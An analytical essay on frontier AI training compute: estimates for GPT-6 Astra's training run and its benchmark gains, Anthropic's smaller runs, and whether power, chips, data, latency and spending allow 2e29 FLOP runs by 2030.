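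OpenAI's naming made the prediction somewhat easier to fulfil. Epoch wrote about OpenAI's "next flagship model" and called it GPT-6, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before Astra. OpenAI decides which model gets a new whole number, and it may well have kept "GPT-6" for a model with a much larger training run. If it had called GPT-5.5 "GPT-6", the public evidence about Astra's cluster would have little bearing on whether Epoch was right.

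Whether growth has returned to its earlier trend depends on the starting point. Epoch put growth for the models with the most compute at fivefold a year. The 16-fold rise in the 13 months after GPT-5 is much faster than that. Growth since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, is slower. The middle estimate for Astra is 37 times GPT-4's compute after three and a half years, or 2.8-fold growth a year. OpenAI's old convention of a hundredfold increase per whole version number would have required about 2e29 FLOP for GPT-6, about 270 times the middle estimate.

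The split between pre-training and RL is still unknown. Brockman added that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but didn't say whether he meant the final run. Epoch argued that GPT-5 used less compute because OpenAI had not yet learned to do RL productively at GPT-4.5's scale. Astra's larger total would support that explanation if OpenAI had since learned to do this, but the total could also have come mainly from pre-training.

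### What the larger run bought

Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, were very uneven. The Epoch Capabilities Index scores below, which combine many benchmarks on one scale, come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The other scores come from OpenAI's launch post.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
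| AutomationBench (work in business software) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra ranked first on Epoch's index with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Astra with a score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

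Despite the tie on the last index, individual results changed a lot in both directions. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, fell from 92% to 51%. Its accuracy on the same test rose by four points. In coding, it scored two points higher than Sol with a third of the tokens. But it lost about 80 points on a chess-style rating scale for professional tasks from 44 occupations, and two or three points in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

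The size of the overall gain therefore depends on which tests an index includes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* puts Astra ahead by 53 to 47 on a later version of the index, which includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a form of AutomationBench. OpenAI had reported large gains on both tests. So the near-tie at launch is poor evidence that the extra compute didn't improve the model.

It would also be wrong to credit the gains to pre-training alone, because OpenAI says it changed pre-training, RL and alignment training together. It also describes "targeted training for professional environments", which could account for much of the rise on tasks like those in AutomationBench. The architecture may have changed too. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the model "lightly looped", meaning that it runs some of its layers more than once, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

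To separate these causes, someone would have to give the old and new pre-trained models the same RL and compare the results. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI keeps the models' weights private. The effects also may not simply add together. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model has a higher performance ceiling under RL, so part of the benefit of more pre-training might appear only after RL.

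Price is weak evidence that Astra is larger than Sol, because OpenAI may simply be charging more for a better model. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times as much as Sol. Artificial Analysis also measured slower output from Astra, at 54 tokens per second compared with Sol's 68, which would also fit a larger model.

### Anthropic's smaller runs

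Epoch expected the slow growth in training compute to end across the industry, and this part of its forecast looks weaker. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including RL, and often considerably less. A reply points out that the statement covers "most of the Claude models we released this year", so the strongest ones, such as Fable, may have used more.

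If that account is accurate, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times GPT-4's training compute, and less than most estimates for GPT-4.5. The reply suggests that Claude Opus 5 might be one of them. It scored 63.1 on the Artificial Analysis index at Astra's launch, against Astra's 61.2. If so, Anthropic matched Astra on that index with at most an eighth of Astra's compute, going by the middle estimate. The comparison would be less striking if Opus 5 had learned from the output of a larger Claude model, because Opus 5's total would not include the compute used to train that larger model.

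## Can training runs keep growing until 2030?

Developers do not always train on as much compute as they could, as GPT-5 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models show. Epoch AI had studied how much they could use a year before its article on GPT-5. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year and concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and GPT-4 had used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

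Epoch considered four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency (delays that adding more chips can't remove). For each, it estimated the largest training run possible in 2030, assuming a run lasts two to nine months. The ranges are 80% intervals.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
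| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

### Power

Epoch based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 3.8e25 FLOP. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster therefore needed 27 megawatts.

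A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected three changes to keep the power demand from growing as much:

- Chips would do four times as much computation per watt, if efficiency kept improving by 28% a year.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but need about half the power.
- Training runs would last three times as long, or about seven months. This saves no energy, but it spreads the use over more time.

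Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

Epoch rounds this to 6 gigawatts (GW), about 200 times what Llama needed. At the time, all US data centers together drew an average of about 20 GW.

Six gigawatts is slightly more than Epoch expected a single campus to have. A 5 GW campus could still complete the run if it trained for more than 300 days, but in 100 days it would reach only about 7e28 FLOP. The alternative is to train at several sites at once. Each site processes part of a batch (the group of tokens the model learns from before its parameters change), and the sites then exchange results. Even on a fiber loop connecting all the main US data center regions, the exchange would delay each batch by only about a tenth of a second. Epoch thought developers could build fast enough links for this.

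To estimate the power available across sites, Epoch projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money to supplying the power for larger training runs. Epoch estimated that even if developers had to pay for new power plants, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants in the US had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

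### Chips and data

At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, 16 million H100s would take six months to perform 2e29 FLOP. Epoch rounded this up to 20 million and assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so world supply would have to reach about 100 million. Limited capacity to make high-bandwidth memory and package it with processors was holding back output. Epoch expected output to grow by 30% to 100% a year, based on the industry's expansion plans. In its median projection, a single training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

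For data, Epoch used the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with the six operations per token and parameter, this makes training compute proportional to the square of the number of tokens:

training compute = 6 × tokens × (tokens / 20) = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of text, over 30 times the largest known training dataset in 2024. Training on all of it once would allow a run of 7.5e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, so developers would have to add other data or repeat some of the text.

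Images and video could add another 400 trillion tokens, but that figure depends on how many text tokens each image counts as. Epoch's estimates ranged from 2 to 290, which helps explain why data has the widest range of the four limits. Epoch left out synthetic data, which is generated by models. It thought relying on it might roughly double the compute needed for a given model, because generating the data also takes compute.

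### The latency wall

More chips can speed up the work within a batch, because they can process its tokens in parallel. But each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards, and the next batch cannot start until the parameters have changed. This sets a minimum time for the whole run:

minimum time = latency per layer × number of layers × (training tokens / batch size)

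Larger batches reduce the number of training steps only up to the critical batch size. Beyond that size, adding more tokens to a batch barely improves what the model learns from it, so a developer with more data has to run more batches one after another. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so each batch takes longer.

Epoch counted eight matrix multiplications per layer that must run in sequence, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Within a server of eight chips, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds including communication, or about 110 microseconds per layer. Epoch rounded this to 120 and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, a speculative estimate of GPT-4's batch size. Under these assumptions, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and about 900 layers. Training it would take about 230 million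 batches and a total of 6e31 FLOP.

In practice, training a model that large would require splitting each multiplication across many servers. This raises the latency to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP. The final range also allows for the possibility that the critical batch size grows with the model.

Latency would not prevent a training run of 2e29 FLOP. By the same formula, the model would have about 400 layers and train on 14 million batches. Even at 400 microseconds per layer, the run could finish in about 26 days.

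### What developers use their chips for

Epoch's conclusion covered only whether a 2e29 FLOP run was feasible. It estimated that the cluster would cost about $200 billion and left open whether anyone would pay for it. Developers may choose smaller runs than are feasible, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The largest runs had reached about 5e25 FLOP by August 2024, so fourfold annual growth implied about 2e26 a year later. GPT-5 used a quarter of that by Epoch's median estimate, because post-training improved the model for less compute. A much larger run was technically possible in 2025, since xAI had released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP.

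A training run also competes with inference and experiments for chips. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that multiplying training compute by 100 every two years was unrealistic, because capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. He said that doing so every three years might be feasible, since it would require about fivefold growth a year. He expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027. The upper part of the range for GPT-6 Astra is above that, so he may have been slightly too cautious.

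Epoch AI's 2024 report probably overestimated the share of a developer's compute that would go to one training run. It assumed 80%, on the reasoning that if compute grows fourfold a year, inference for last year's models takes only a small part of it. But by Epoch AI's estimates, inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and final training runs made up only about a tenth of its spending on research compute in 2024. A company can concentrate its chips on one run for a few months, so these yearly averages understate the share a run can use at its peak. Still, GPT-6 Astra's cluster was equivalent to only about 15% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

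OpenAI and its main rivals do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch's later median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. The rest serves smaller developers, open-weight models, recommender systems and other uses.

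Inference may soon need a larger share of compute. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, running a large open-weight model, could have produced about 20 billion tokens per second in late 2025 if requests were short. For the very long requests common in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps, the estimate falls to 500 million. They put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, so there may already have been too few chips for long requests. They also estimate that supply is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold.

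The demand figures are rough because they come from proxies such as Google's token counts and usage by engineers at a few large companies. Later data on supply are a little better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold over a year, which is still less than half the estimated growth in demand. You reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, which makes training more expensive too.

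### Where growth stands in late 2026

If training compute had grown fourfold a year from 5e25 FLOP in August 2024, it would have reached about 9e26 FLOP by September 2026. The middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 7.8e26, with a range of 3.2e26 to 1.6e27, so OpenAI's largest run was close to the trend. The comparison depends heavily on the starting point, though. GPT-4 was well ahead of other models when it came out in March 2023, and fourfold annual growth from there gives 2.7e27, which is above the high estimate for Astra.

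The hardware would have allowed a larger run. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. Under the assumptions behind the middle estimate for Astra (90 days, 40% utilization and 16-bit numbers), a data center of that size could train a model with 3.4e27 FLOP, nearly four times the trend value. This is an upper limit, because SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, and a data center does not necessarily work as one training cluster.

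Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, planned sites in Cedar Rapids and Louisiana, with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents each, would bring the record back to its trend around the start of 2028.

Power is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW for computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to about 1.2 GW, so the largest campus is already within the 1 to 5 GW range that Epoch gave for 2030.

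The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.7 GW in 2028. That implies slower growth than the recent pace, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts at a doubling every ten months. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing only at the planned rate, a single campus would reach 6 GW around the end of 2029, just in time for a 2e29 FLOP training run in 2030.

Growth in chip supply has slowed. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Even so, the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At this rate, the total would pass 100 million during 2027, reaching the number Epoch thought necessary.

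Hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers, are paying for most of this. Their capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues, who cite a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch calculated in June that capital spending at five of them would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

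### Can the spending keep up?

Epoch's 2024 report assessed what was feasible. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch report that Google DeepMind commissioned, forecast that training compute would probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The largest models of 2030 would then use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. With Grok 4 as the starting point, that is 5e29 FLOP, two and a half times the 2024 report's estimate and more than Epoch had thought a single campus could support.

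Epoch had also become less worried about data because reasoning models generate much of their own training data during RL. It devoted a chapter to investment, arguing that AI could earn enough to justify the cost if it automated a significant share of the work in the economy.

The strongest objection comes from You's 2026 article, although it does not discuss the 2024 report. OpenAI had been increasing its compute about fourfold a year, while the world's total grew threefold. OpenAI can keep outpacing the total only while there are chips to take from other users. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute, at these rates they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the total. To sustain fourfold growth, capital spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1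 trillion in 2027 to at least $4 trillion in 2029. He thinks this is possible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Training runs could grow faster than the world's total AI compute for several years, according to Epoch's 2025 report, because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of the installed stock. GPT-6 Astra's cluster made up an even smaller share, just over 1% of the stock operating in spring 2026. Financing may also be less of a constraint than the totals suggest. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch concluded in an August case study of the company that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

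The table gives a rough projection of how much room this leaves. It starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, two-thirds of them sold that year, and assumes sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026. In the last column, spending then stays at its 2026 level while chips offer 30% more computing power per dollar each year, roughly the historical rate. Both projections ignore chips going out of use.

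| World stock, million H100-equivalents | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Spending stays at its 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 53 | 53 |
| End of 2027 | 137 | 97 |
| End of 2028 | 345 | 153 |
| End of 2029 | 866 | 226 |
| **Share of the 2029 stock needed for a 2e29 run** | **2%** | **7%** |

There therefore seem to be enough chips for a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030, even if spending stops growing. But the run would need 7% of the world's chips for six months. That is half or more of what a developer with OpenAI's 2025 share would have, and You had already objected to tying up that much for three months. If developers instead give their largest run the same share of the world's chips as OpenAI gave Astra, for the same length of time and with the same number format, the largest run in September 2030 would be about 3e28 FLOP in the first scenario and 9e27 in the second.
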